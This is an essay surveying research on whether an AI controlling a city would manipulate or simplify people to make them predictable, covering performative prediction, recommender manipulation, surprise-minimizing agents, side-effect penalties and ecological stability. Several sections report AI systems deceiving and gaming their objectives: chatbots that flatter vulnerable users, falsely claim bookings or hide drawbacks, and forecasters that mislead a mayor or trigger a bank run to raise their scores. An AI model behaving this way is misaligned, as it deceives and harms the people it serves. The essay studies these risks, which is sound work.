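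Jürgen Schmidhuber had suggested a remedy in 1991, which was to reward an agent for getting better at prediction. No agent can get better at predicting pure static, so it would soon get no reward for watching it. But it would also get no reward for watching people once it had learned all it could about them, much as the scientists lost interest in their happy rats.

### Keeping a copy instead

A controller might also preserve the information and discard the people. Alexander predicted that a curious superintelligence would scan everyone, vaporize the originals and then run mostly crude simulations. A controller might instead keep a sample of the population, or an archive of books, seeds and genomes.

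Samples often miss rare things. If one resident in 10,000 has some unusual skill, a random sample of 1,000 residents has a 90% chance of including nobody who has it. Scanning everyone avoids this problem, but the AI has to decide in advance what to record, and the scan doesn't preserve anything else. Simulated people are also cut off from the real world. If the AI doesn't know about a new blight, it can't put it in a simulated field for a simulated farmer to discover.

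These gaps matter more if the AI doesn't know what it will want to find out later. Suppose it could gain 10 units by clearing a valley where farmers grow an unusual bean. The bean has a 25% chance of being worth 30 units and is otherwise worthless. If the AI had to make a final decision today, it would clear the valley, because it expects only 7.5 units from keeping it. But suppose it will learn the bean's worth next year, and a year's delay would reduce the gain from clearing to 9 units. If it waits, it can keep the valley if the bean is valuable and clear it if not, for an expected 0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 9 = 14.25 units. This is more than the 10 units from clearing now, so it should wait.

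Economists use "option value" to mean the value of keeping a choice open. Here it mostly delays the loss, since the AI still clears the valley three times out of four. Option value could protect the valley for longer if new questions kept coming up, but nobody can say how much the answers to unknown questions will be worth.

An archive can also provide option value. If the AI could store the beans in a freezer, it could clear the valley today and expect 10 + 7.5 = 17.5 units, more than it would get by waiting. This would fail if the bean's value depended on how the farmers grow or cook it and the AI had kept no record of their methods.

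The history of biology supports both sides. In the 1960s, the microbiologist Thomas Brock collected a heat-loving bacterium from the hot springs of Yellowstone. Two decades later, one of its enzymes became a standard tool for copying DNA, by a method that didn't exist when he collected the bacterium. If someone had destroyed the springs before he collected it, biologists might never have found the enzyme. But Brock had deposited a sample in a collection, so by the time biologists needed the enzyme, they could get the bacterium from there.

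Morris (2025), in *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)*, argues that an AI could never be sure it had copied what people learn from experience. Morris draws on the philosopher Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who learns every physical fact about the colour blue while living in a black-and-white room. When she sees the sky, she seems to learn something new. Morris concludes that an AI couldn't check from outside whether its knowledge included this kind of insight. Since it couldn't know what it would lose, its safest policy would be to preserve people, unless they threatened it.

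This is a good reason for the AI to doubt its copies, but it doesn't show that the originals are worth much to it. If Mary's new knowledge never affects what she says or does, it can't help the AI make better decisions. If it does, the AI can benefit by asking her, and she is worth as much to it as her answers. The AI would also be uncertain about what it might learn from new kinds of mind, and preserving people could use resources it needed to create those minds.

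### What the motive would protect

An AI that relied on people for information would have some reason not to influence them. If it persuaded everyone that demand for bread would be high tomorrow, their estimates would only repeat its own forecast. Morris also argues that coercion can destroy the conditions in which people produce knowledge, so the AI would have reason to respect their autonomy. This is convincing for some kinds of knowledge, since a frightened farmer may say whatever she thinks the AI wants to hear. But scientists learn a great deal from caged rats, and an AI could similarly learn how people cope with hunger or isolation by starving them or locking them up.

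Even Musk's nature reserve would protect only part of what people care about. Chimpanzees in a reserve may be left to live much as they like, but they don't choose its borders or how many of them it holds. Of a million residents, the AI might keep a thousand who differed widely and discard the rest. As Mowshowitz points out, people might not enjoy lives that an AI had arranged to be as interesting as possible. Apart from any protection that diversity gives against shocks, an AI that wanted only information would have reason to keep some human variety, but it could get that information without leaving people free or making them happy.

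## Experiments with learners that change their own inputs

A forecasting AI might learn to make the city's residents easier to predict, even if nobody intended it to, depending partly on how developers train it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested this on very simple learning systems.

Krueger and colleagues' main example is a news site whose recommender is rewarded for predicting what users will click. It can become more accurate by predicting users better or by making users easier to predict, either by changing their interests or by driving away the ones who are hard to predict. They call this second route auto-induced distributional shift, meaning a change that a learning system causes in the data it will later receive. A crash predictor trained in summer also receives unfamiliar data when the roads freeze, but that shift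 isn't auto-induced because the predictor didn't cause the weather. Auto-induced shift can also be welcome, as when a collision alarm makes drivers brake and its later data contain fewer collisions.

They define an incentive as present if a behaviour would improve the learner's performance. It is revealed if the learner, with enough capacity and training, would learn that behaviour more often than by chance, and hidden otherwise. The learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way. Everitt and colleagues' diagrams can help show that an incentive is present, but finding out whether a training method reveals it takes an experiment. A learner may not pursue even a revealed incentive, perhaps because it has too little data or has found an easier way to improve.

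### A test with two targets

In the first experiment, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero. One, the fixed target, always has a variance of 1. The other, the changeable target, has a variance that drops to zero at the next step whenever the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the fixed target.

The expected squared error of any prediction ŷ of a number that averages zero is

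$$E[(\hat{y} - y)^2] = \hat{y}^2 + \text{Var}(y)$$

The best honest prediction is therefore zero for both targets. If the learner instead predicts just over 0.5 for the fixed target, its error rises by about 0.5² = 0.25, but from the next step the changeable target stops varying for as long as the learner keeps making that prediction.

| Variance of the changeable target | Total error per step, honest | Total error per step, manipulating |
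|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.25 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.25 |

A far-sighted learner benefits from manipulation whenever the variance exceeds 0.25. If it values the next step half as much as the present one, the variance has to exceed 0.5. A short-sighted learner considers only the penalty for manipulation, so it should always predict zero.

Ordinary training adjusts each prediction in the direction that would have reduced the latest error. Learners that Krueger and colleagues trained this way passed the test. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. These learners often failed, although each one still adjusted its own predictions only to reduce the latest error. If a learner happened to predict more than 0.5 for the fixed target, its next error on the changeable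 target was smaller, so it tended to rank higher and its copies spread, without any learner needing to model this effect.

The second experiment is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own past. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point now and raises its reward by a full point in the next round. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues told the learner to maximize only its present reward, so they counted defection as a pass. Learners given ordinary training again passed, but population-based training often led learners to cooperate, especially when the population was large and replacements were frequent.

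One explanation is that selection rewards learners for benefits that arrive after several steps. But learners sometimes cooperated even when the researchers replaced the worst ones after every step, which leaves no time for a delayed benefit to arrive. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also responds to a correlation. A learner that is cooperating now was probably cooperating one step earlier, so it is probably receiving the reward for that now. They found that the same correlation affected Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from experience. Without a population, 10 of 30 Q-learners learned to cooperate most of the time, although only when the researchers gave them a particular first memory and starting state.

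Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that invests in one copy then leaves the benefit to whichever learner arrives next. Context swapping brought manipulation close to the level of ordinary training in both experiments, and all the Q-learners passed. The main exception was a population of ten learners with replacement after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

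### The simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues next simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrived, the recommender chose an article for the top position and the user clicked on something. A population of 20 recommenders competed on how accurately they predicted the clicks.

Population-based training made the recommenders more accurate and faster to learn. It also made users' interests change faster and further, and the mix of users change faster. After a few hundred steps, one type of user typically made up almost the whole audience. The entropy of user types therefore fell from about 3.3 bits, when all ten were about equally common, to nearly zero.

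However, the researchers built this shift into the environment. Whenever the recommender put a topic at the top, the user's interest in it rose, and users' loyalty to the site depended on how much the top article interested them. The simulation shows that a different training method can strengthen a shift that the environment already makes possible, even if developers leave the measure of success unchanged. Only field data can show how much real recommenders narrow their audiences.

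The extra shift appeared only among recommenders with accuracy above 60%. Below that level, population-based training caused less shift than ordinary training. A company that tested a weak recommender and found no manipulation might therefore be wrong to expect none from a stronger one.

Context swapping failed here. Krueger and colleagues think this is because the copies of the site drifted apart, so the best recommendations for one audience were no longer the best for another. Real cities differ too, so moving forecasters between them might not work any better.

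### Learners that influence people

Later experiments used more detailed simulated users. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll and colleagues proposed estimating, before a recommender is deployed, how it would change people's preferences. They compared the predicted changes with ones they considered safe, and trained recommenders with a penalty for departing from the safe changes. The penalized recommenders stayed significantly closer to them. But the method can't observe preferences directly, so it has to infer them from behaviour, using assumptions about how people choose.

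In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to get a thumbs-up from simulated users. The starting model had already had safety training and rarely caused problems in most of their tests. Within a few rounds of training, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal, if those users rewarded encouragement. When only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the model learned to recognize them and behaved appropriately with nearly everyone else.

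This is good evidence that training on feedback can produce manipulation, but much weaker evidence that it makes people more alike. The model got more approval by treating users differently, so it exploited the variety among them. Two of the other tests are closer to variety reduction. In one, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The researchers set up the test so that users who tried it enjoyed it and gave better ratings afterwards, and the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks so that more users would try it.

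In the other, users asked a chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool always failed. The chatbot learned to claim that it had made the booking. When the researchers filtered such lies out of the training data, it learned to talk users out of travelling, for example by asking whether they wanted to visit New York in that weather. Similarly, an AI that couldn't supply the city with fish might persuade residents not to want fish.

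All the users in these experiments were simulated, and most had little chance to protect themselves. Two papers model users who do protect themselves. In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), users sometimes ignore recommendations on purpose to keep their tastes from drifting, as surveys suggest real users do. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) finds conditions in which such users do better than passive ones, even though they consume less. This works for films because people can watch something else or nothing, but it would be harder for a resident to ignore the only food delivery in the city.

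### Forecasts that alter what they forecast

A forecast can make itself true without changing what anyone wants. If the city's AI forecasts that residents will eat 100 tonnes of bread, and therefore delivers 100 tonnes, they will eat 100 tonnes even if they wanted 150. King and Mertens (2023) observe in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* that true predictions are hard to fault, and argue that automation makes the problems of self-fulfilling prophecies worse.

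*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) recounts how the Black-Scholes-Merton model for pricing options "made itself true" after traders adopted it, by changing how they traded. In Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a machine built only to make accurate predictions ends up interfering with the world through those predictions.

Perdomo and colleagues gave the subject its usual name, performative prediction, in 2020 and distinguished two kinds of successful prediction. A prediction is performatively stable if no other prediction would score better on the outcomes that follow from publishing it. It is performatively optimal if it gets the best score when every possible prediction is scored on the outcomes it would itself produce. The two can differ, and Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions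 with proper scoring rules*, studied what this means for forecasters that try to maximize their accuracy scores.

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters the best expected score for reporting their true beliefs. Most work on these rules assumes that forecasts don't affect events, an assumption that a 1956 paper stated explicitly, according to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025). One such rule, the quadratic score, doubles the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, then subtracts the sum of the squares of all the forecast probabilities. The best expected score is 0.5 for a fair coin and 1 for a coin that always lands heads. A forecaster that can influence the coin can therefore raise its expected score by making the coin less fair.

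Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, so if the AI publishes a probability *p*, the actual probability becomes

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9)$$

A forecaster could honestly publish 10%, 60% or 90%, because publishing any of these forecasts gives the run exactly that probability. The table shows the quadratic scores for these forecasts and two others.

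| Published chance of a run | Actual chance after publication | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8% | 0.84 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.82 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.52 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.82 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.89 |

The AI gets the highest expected score by announcing that a bank run is certain. This is slightly dishonest, because the bank has a 5% chance of escaping, and it is disastrous for the bank. If readers responded differently, the AI might score best by calming them. Rewarding accuracy favours certain outcomes, whether or not they are good.

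Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never honest, setting aside forecasts that rule out an outcome. In 948 simulations with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecast missed the true probabilities by an average distance of 0.1, which is like moving 7 percentage points from one outcome to another. With two outcomes, a special scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as desired if the forecast's influence has a known limit, but the rule must penalize errors enormously more at some probabilities than at others. No scoring rule can guarantee such closeness when there are three or more outcomes.

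Honest forecasts don't always make the world more predictable. In the bank example, a forecast of 60% is as honest as one of 10% but leaves readers much less certain what will happen. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves more generally that predictions can match the outcomes they cause and still have the worst possible expected loss. The preference for more certain outcomes therefore comes from choosing forecasts for their expected scores, and an AI that was only honest wouldn't have it.

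### Asking what each choice would lead to

One way to stop a forecast from influencing a decision is to ask the AI what would happen under each available choice. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) explains why this can fail. Suppose a mayor asks the AI about two plans for feeding the city. An open market has a 50% chance of keeping everyone fed, and a fixed ration has a 25% chance. If the AI reports these figures, the mayor chooses the market, whose outcome is harder to predict. If the AI instead claims that the market has only a 20% chance, the mayor chooses the ration, and the AI gets a better expected score because it can be fairly confident that the ration will fail. The mayor never learns what would have happened under the market, so the lie doesn't lower the AI's score.

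Hudson proposes using two forecasters and scoring each on its own accuracy minus the other's. If both know the true probabilities, steering the mayor towards the ration makes the task easier for both, so neither gains. Each can still gain by correcting the other's mistakes. Hudson proves that, in equilibrium, a decision-maker who uses a suitable rule for combining the forecasts will choose the plan they would prefer if they knew the truth.

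Hudson also tested the idea in a toy environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. Models trained without the competitive score steered decisions towards whatever was easiest to predict, and the decision-maker's results levelled off early. The competitive score prevented this and also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned it. As in the simulated news site, the incentive was deliberately built in, because training adjusted forecasts according to how they would affect the decision. The remedy also needs someone outside the competition to set the scores and make the decision, so a superintelligence that had taken over the mayor's job would not face this check.

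### Short-sightedness as a safeguard

The learners that passed Krueger and colleagues' tests mostly did so because each adjustment took account of only one step. Oesterheld and colleagues recommend a similar approach for forecasters, in which developers repeatedly treat the latest outcomes as given, improve the forecast to match them and publish it. This usually leads towards an honest forecast, without giving the AI an incentive to choose one honest forecast over another.

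But the AI may still settle on a forecast that causes harm. If the newspaper first publishes a 50% chance of a run and keeps correcting its forecast in this way, the figure will drift down to 10%. If it starts at 70%, the figure will drift up to 90%, and the bank will probably fail even though nothing rewarded the AI for causing a panic. Krueger and colleagues similarly point out that a learner with no incentive to change people's interests may still change them by accident, because it doesn't necessarily have an incentive to preserve them.

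Short-sightedness is also easy to lose. Suppose a company runs a short-sighted forecaster in each of a hundred cities and every year replaces the least accurate with copies of the most accurate. This is population-based training with cities instead of simulated environments, and it could select for forecasters that make residents easier to predict. Hudson lists economic competition among the pressures that could have this effect. A model might also learn to search for the forecast that would score best. Or it might train on historical data, which it couldn't influence, and then behave differently once people act on its forecasts. Depriving a forecaster of knowledge about itself may not be enough either, because *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* argues that self-fulfilling prophecies can arise without such knowledge.

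Learners can also manipulate people within a short horizon. Williams and colleagues' chatbots learned to mislead users in conversations of only one or two turns. Training them over as many as ten turns didn't make them significantly more harmful, but the researchers attribute this to unstable training and expect manipulation to become more effective with better methods.

A controller that keeps a city supplied has to be far-sighted, because it must store grain in summer for the winter. Developers could combine a short-sighted forecaster with a separate far-sighted planner. The forecaster would have no reason to make residents predictable, but the planner might, if it could deliver supplies more reliably to a predictable city.

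### From toy learners to a superintelligence

The two-target test shows that selection can produce manipulation in a system too simple to understand what it is doing. This makes it harder to dismiss the idea of machine manipulation as a projection of human ambition. A superintelligence wouldn't need a population of copies to find the same strategy by chance, since it could work out in advance how its forecasts would affect people. It could also work out that its developers didn't want it to manipulate people, but it would refrain only if its goal gave it a reason to.

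The test provides much less evidence about how often manipulation would be worthwhile. Both targets are random noise, so the learner can't improve its honest predictions and can reduce its error only by manipulation. The city's AI would have many ways to reduce its error, such as installing better meters or building a granary. The learner's manipulation also always works, for a fixed penalty of 0.25, whereas residents might ignore a forecast, resent it or deliberately do the opposite.

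The researchers also chose which kind of influence would help a learner succeed, and in their test it was the kind that removes variation. If the city's AI had to forecast only total electricity demand, which is steadier when households vary independently, the same selection process could favour forecasters that kept people eating dinner at different times.

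## Experiments with agents that avoid surprise or change

Krueger and colleagues' learners reduced variation because doing so improved their predictions. Other researchers have rewarded agents directly for keeping their surroundings familiar, or penalized them for changing things. Some of these agents stopped everything that moved, while others hid, kept their balance or drove more slowly. Comparing these agents helps show when a preference for stability leads an agent to stop the world from changing.

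### Agents that seek the familiar

In *SMiRL* (short for surprise minimizing reinforcement learning), Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) rewarded agents for reaching familiar states. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward.

The agent records the states it has met so far in an episode (one run of the task) and uses them to estimate how likely each state is. When it reaches a new state *s*, its reward is

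$$r(s) = \log p(s)$$

where *p* is that estimate. Suppose an agent estimates that a street is quiet 90% of the time and crowded 10% of the time. With base-2 logarithms, finding the street quiet earns −0.15 and finding it crowded earns −3.3. The agent then adds what it found to its record, so each state becomes more familiar with every visit. It earns the most by returning to a few states again and again, which keeps the entropy of the states it visits low.

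The agent also plans ahead, so it may accept some surprise now to avoid more later. Berseth and colleagues illustrate this with a robot outdoors in changeable weather. Building a shelter puts the robot in unfamiliar states, but once it is inside, it sees the same walls every day.

They tested the method in worlds that change whether or not the agent acts. In Tetris, blocks keep falling and fill the board unless the player clears them. The agent never saw the score, but it learned to play almost perfectly, as well as an agent trained to avoid losing. In the shooting game Doom, it learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff and to stay on a pedestal while objects flew at it. Agents that sought novelty did badly at these tasks. In Tetris they made ever more varied patterns of blocks, and in the cliff task the humanoid jumped off.

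Only some of these skills reduce variety in the world. The Tetris agent removed blocks, but the humanoid steadied its own body while the objects kept flying. In a haunted house, the agent escaped its pursuers by finding a room they couldn't enter, which it needed an extra reward for exploring to do. The pursuers remained as free as before. An agent that avoids surprise may therefore remove a disturbance, learn to withstand it or leave.

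In a world where little changes on its own, an agent that avoids surprise may not need to do anything. Berseth and colleagues compared agents that sought familiarity or novelty with agents that acted at random. In Tetris, seeking familiarity lowered their measure of entropy by 11.9 and seeking novelty raised it by 1.5. In the Atari game Berzerk, seeking familiarity lowered it by 2.9 and seeking novelty raised it by 17.2. They expected their method to do poorly on most Atari games, where an agent can often keep things familiar without learning any skill. A city is more like Tetris, because people would keep surprising an AI that did nothing.

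A familiar state also needn't be simple. When the researchers filled the agent's record in advance with a checkerboard pattern, the agent arranged its Tetris blocks to match. An AI that began with records of a lively city might try to keep the city lively, although it would get the most reward by repeating that city's most typical day.

### Hiding, watching and stopping

An agent that sees only part of its world can avoid surprise by looking away. Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Information is Power*, using a world with two rooms, one empty and the other containing moving particles. The agent can walk, wait or tag a particle, which stops it permanently. It gets no direct reward for tagging.

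The researchers compared agents with different objectives. A simplified case shows why the agents behave differently. Suppose a single particle jumps at random among four cells, and an agent in the same room can see all four. The table gives the results in bits, after the agent has settled into each course of action.

| What the agent does | Entropy of what it sees | Information gained per step | Entropy of its beliefs over the whole episode |
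|---|---|---|---|
| Hides in the empty room | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Watches the particle | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Stops the particle | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that minimizes surprise in what it sees can hide from a moving particle or stop it. Hiding is easier, because the agent must face the particle before stopping it. An agent that seeks information should watch the particle and leave it moving, because it can learn nothing more from a particle that has stopped.

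The agent in the last column minimizes the entropy of the states it believes the world passes through, including the parts it can't see. If this agent hides, it thinks the particle could be in any of the four cells. If it watches, it knows where the particle is at each moment, but over the episode its beliefs still cover all four cells. Only stopping the particle makes the agent's beliefs both certain and constant.

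Rhinehart and colleagues ran the experiment in worlds of two sizes. The small world is a five-by-five grid with two particles, and the agent sees the three-by-three area around it. The large world is a fifteen-by-fifteen grid with five particles, and the agent sees a five-by-five area. Each episode lasts 100 steps. The table gives averages over 150 test episodes for each objective.

| What earns the agent reward | Stopped, small world | In view, small world | Stopped, large world | In view, large world |
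|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar observations | 25% | 27% | 11% | 9% |
| Gaining information | 0% | 55% | 26% | 23% |
| Steady beliefs | 50% | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Steady beliefs, with a bonus for uncertainty | 95% | 66% | 58% | 46% |
| Nothing (acts at random) | 61% | 28% | 27% | 14% |

The agent that sought familiar observations often hid in the empty room. In both worlds, it stopped fewer particles than an agent acting at random, which sometimes stopped one by luck. The information-seeking agent kept the small world's particles in view about twice as often as the random agent, but never stopped them.

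An agent rewarded only for steady beliefs didn't reliably freeze particles, and in the large world it stopped none. The successful agent also received a bonus for being uncertain, which encouraged it to explore. Rhinehart and colleagues point out that an agent has no incentive to control objects it doesn't know exist, so they used a separate exploring agent to help gather data about the world. A superintelligent AI would know about the city's hauliers, so they couldn't count on being overlooked.

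The same objectives produced similar differences in Doom. The agent with steady beliefs and the bonus shot 28.2 monsters per episode, about as many as an agent trained on the game's score (28.0). The information-seeking agent shot 0.2. It turned until it found a monster nearby and then kept the monster in view.

Rhinehart and colleagues also imagine an agent in a field with a wandering goat. To keep its beliefs steady, the agent would first find the goat and then build a fence around it. They warn that an agent like this might trap or destroy living things, unless it expected to avoid more uncertainty by cooperating with them. Several such robots in one place might learn to disable each other.

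This is the closest any of these experiments comes to removing independent actors, but the particles are much easier to remove than people because a single tag always works. Unlike the hauliers, the particles also supply nothing the agent uses.

### Steadier office workers

*Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues, 2021) applied Berseth and colleagues' method to simulated office workers' use of electricity. Each day, a controller set hourly prices, and the workers moved their electricity use to cheaper hours. The controller's main task was to lower the building's energy bill. It also received a reward for seeing familiar patterns of use, and the researchers could adjust the weight of that reward.

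For this controller, avoiding surprise meant keeping people's behaviour the same from day to day. When the reward for avoiding surprise had a weight of 0.12, the workers' energy use was steadier than under a controller trained only to cut the bill. The controller also settled on a good policy after about 50,000 steps instead of 110,000, and eventually did equally well at cutting the bill. With a weight of 0.01, the extra reward made no significant difference. With weights of 0.25 or more, the controller did worse than one without the extra reward, perhaps because avoiding surprise discouraged it from trying new prices.

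So a moderate preference for familiarity made people more predictable without hurting the main task, but it didn't make their energy demand easier to meet. The workers crowded their energy use into the hours just before the price rose, and Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that such peaks would be bad for the grid if many buildings did the same. They attribute the peaks to the simulation, which didn't penalize them, and suggest rewarding the controller for spreading demand more evenly.

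The workers were also simpler than real ones. They responded to high prices by shifting their use, and the controller learned to rely on this. Real workers might complain about the prices or charge their laptops at home. The experiment shows that a controller can use prices to steady people who respond in a fixed way, but it gives little idea of how well this would work on people whose responses vary.

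### Penalties that make an agent interfere

Developers might try to protect the city by penalizing an AI for changing it. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) found that a badly designed penalty can have the opposite effect by giving the agent a reason to stop people from changing things.

They wanted agents to avoid needless damage, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room. At each step, the agent receives

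$$r - \beta\, d(s; s')$$

where *r* is its reward for the task, *d* measures how far the present state *s* has moved from a baseline state *s′*, and β sets the size of the penalty. The agent can still break eggs to make an omelette if the task reward is large enough.

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. One test of it used a small simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person. The agent has to reach a goal square, which it can do just as quickly whether or not it touches the dish. An agent with no penalty left the dish alone. An agent with a penalty based on the starting state took the dish off the belt, because if the person ate the sushi, the world could never return to that state.

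A penalty like this could count every meal, marriage and new building in the city against the AI. The AI might then have reason to stop the residents from making permanent changes, even though its developers added the penalty to make it leave them alone.

Krakovna and colleagues removed this incentive by changing the baseline to what would have happened if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent gained nothing by saving it. But the new baseline caused another problem in a second test, where the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it reached the end and broke. The agent collected the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken without the agent, and so an intact vase counted as a side effect. By the same logic, an AI that saved a granary from a fire might have reason to burn it down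 afterwards.

The researchers solved this by comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its last action. The agent is penalized for rescuing the vase only once, when it takes the vase off the belt, so it has no reason to put it back. It also has no reason to interfere with the sushi. To catch delayed damage, they compare how events would unfold with and without the last action if the agent did nothing from then on. An agent that puts a vase on the belt is therefore penalized for the breakage before it happens.

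The way of measuring change matters too. If the penalty depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline, breaking a hundred vases is no worse than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues' alternative, relative reachability, averages the loss over every state the world could be in:

$$d(s; s') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} \max\big(R(s'; x) - R(s; x),\, 0\big)$$

Here |S| is the number of states, and R(s; x) is how easily the agent can reach state *x* from state *s*. R is 1 if the agent can certainly get there, however long it takes, and 0 if it can't. Combined with the last-action baseline, this measure avoided all the bad incentives they tested for. They don't claim a complete solution, since there may be bad incentives they hadn't considered.

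Relative reachability comes close to a direct penalty for reducing variety. Suppose the AI could otherwise bring about any of the city's 1,024 states, and it permanently limits the hauliers to one of their eight courses of action. It can then reach only 128 states, so the penalty is 896/1,024 = 0.875. But if it imposed a curfew that it could lift at any time, it could still reach every state and the penalty would be zero. A version that also counts delay would penalize the curfew, but perhaps only slightly. The measure protects what the AI can bring about, which can be very different from what the residents are free to do.

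### Switching off the obstacles

An agent can prefer predictability without preferring sameness. Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, penalized agents according to how hard it was to predict each state from the one before. If a lorry visits 16 depots in a fixed order, spending equal time at each, the entropy of its location is 4 bits, but its next stop is always predictable. An agent that only wants predictable changes could therefore leave the lorry running, though one that seeks familiar states could gain by parking it.

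Jarne Ornia and colleagues tested this in a room with moving obstacles and a switch that turned them off. Agents received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, or 0.95 if they used the switch, and −1 if they crashed. The agents trained to be predictable consistently learned to switch off the obstacles, despite the smaller reward. According to the researchers, ordinary agents don't learn to use the switch and try to find a way past the obstacles.

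In other tasks, the predictable agents changed only their own behaviour. When part of the floor was slippery, they walked around it. On a simulated motorway, they drove about 10% more slowly than ordinary agents trained by a similar method, and stopped overtaking. At a roundabout, they drove through as fast as they could, because the roundabout was the main source of unpredictability. These agents had no way to remove the slippery floor or the other cars. The city's AI would be able to remove many more sources of unpredictability, so I think the room with obstacles is the best guide to what it would do if it had the same preference.

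It is much less clear that an AI without this preference would do the same, and these experiments give no reason to expect it from every capable agent. The agents that froze things had rewards that favoured stability for its own sake, or penalties for other people's actions. Agents that were skilled at other tasks didn't freeze things. The information-seeking agent could find particles but left them moving, and the agent with no penalty reached its goal without touching the sushi.

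An agent that cares only about its task may still have an instrumental incentive to freeze things. In the room with obstacles, an agent that never uses the switch and crashes with probability *p* earns 1 − 2*p* on average, assuming it otherwise reaches the goal. If *p* is above 2.5%, this is less than the 0.95 it would earn by using the switch, so a clumsy agent would do better to use it even if it didn't mind surprise, while a very skilful one would do better to leave the obstacles moving. But if using the switch carried no penalty, even an agent that crashed once in a million attempts would gain slightly by using it.

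## What ecology shows about diversity and stability

An AI that simplified a city to make it steadier would be relying on the argument's second premise, that variety makes stable outcomes harder to secure. Ecologists have debated a similar claim since the 1950s, when the usual view was that variety made communities more stable. The zoologist Charles Elton pointed out that pests broke out more often in farm fields than in wild vegetation. Robert MacArthur, an American ecologist, argued that a food web with more links is steadier, because a predator with several kinds of prey can switch when one becomes scarce. *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) describes the reasoning behind the 1950s view, that a large community absorbs the loss of a species more easily because the remaining species have more ways to adjust.

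### May's criterion

In 1972, the physicist turned ecologist Robert May showed that communities put together at random tend to be less stable the more diverse they are. According to *Complex systems in Ecology* (2022), numerical results that Ashby had published with Gardner two years earlier inspired May's model.

May imagined a community in balance and asked what would happen after a small disturbance. If *x* is how far a species has strayed from its usual numbers, then

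$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = -x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} a_{ij}\, x_j$$

The first term pulls each species back towards its usual numbers, as crowding does. The second adds up the effects of all the other species. May chose these effects at random, under assumptions that *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) lists. Any one species affects any other with probability *C*, called the connectance. The effects average zero, and their typical size is σ, the interaction strength. If the number of species *S* is large, the community will almost certainly return to balance when

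$$\sigma\sqrt{SC} < 1$$

and almost certainly won't when the left side is above 1. Roughly speaking, each species feels the effects of about *SC* others. Some push it up and some push it down, so their combined effect grows only with the square root of their number. The community is stable as long as this combined effect is weaker than the pull back towards balance, which May set at 1.

| Community | Species | Connectance | Strength | σ√(SC) | Stable? |
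|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.95 | Yes |
| Twice the species | 200 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.34 | No |
| Twice the species, half the connectance | 200 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.95 | Yes |
| Twice the species, weaker effects | 200 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.89 | Yes |

The second row supports the case for simplifying, since doubling the number of species makes the community unstable. But the last two rows show that a controller could restore stability without removing any species. In the city, a strike by hauliers might stop the bakers, which would close the cafés. The AI could prevent this by disbanding the hauliers, but it could also give the bakers a month's store of flour, so that a strike affected them less. Cutting links can still do harm, since a ban on trade between districts would lower the connectance but leave many people worse off.

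Real communities also aren't random. When foxes multiply, they reduce the number of rabbits, and fewer rabbits means fewer foxes, so the pair tends to correct itself. *Stability Criteria for Complex Ecosystems* (2011) shows that communities of predators and prey can therefore have many more species and stay stable. With a strength of 0.5 and a connectance of 0.1, a random community becomes unstable at about 40 species, but one made up of predators and prey can have about 300. Other patterns lower the limit. It falls to about 18, by a formula in *Stability of Ecological Systems* (2023), if the two effects within each pair tend to have the same sign, with a correlation of 0.5.

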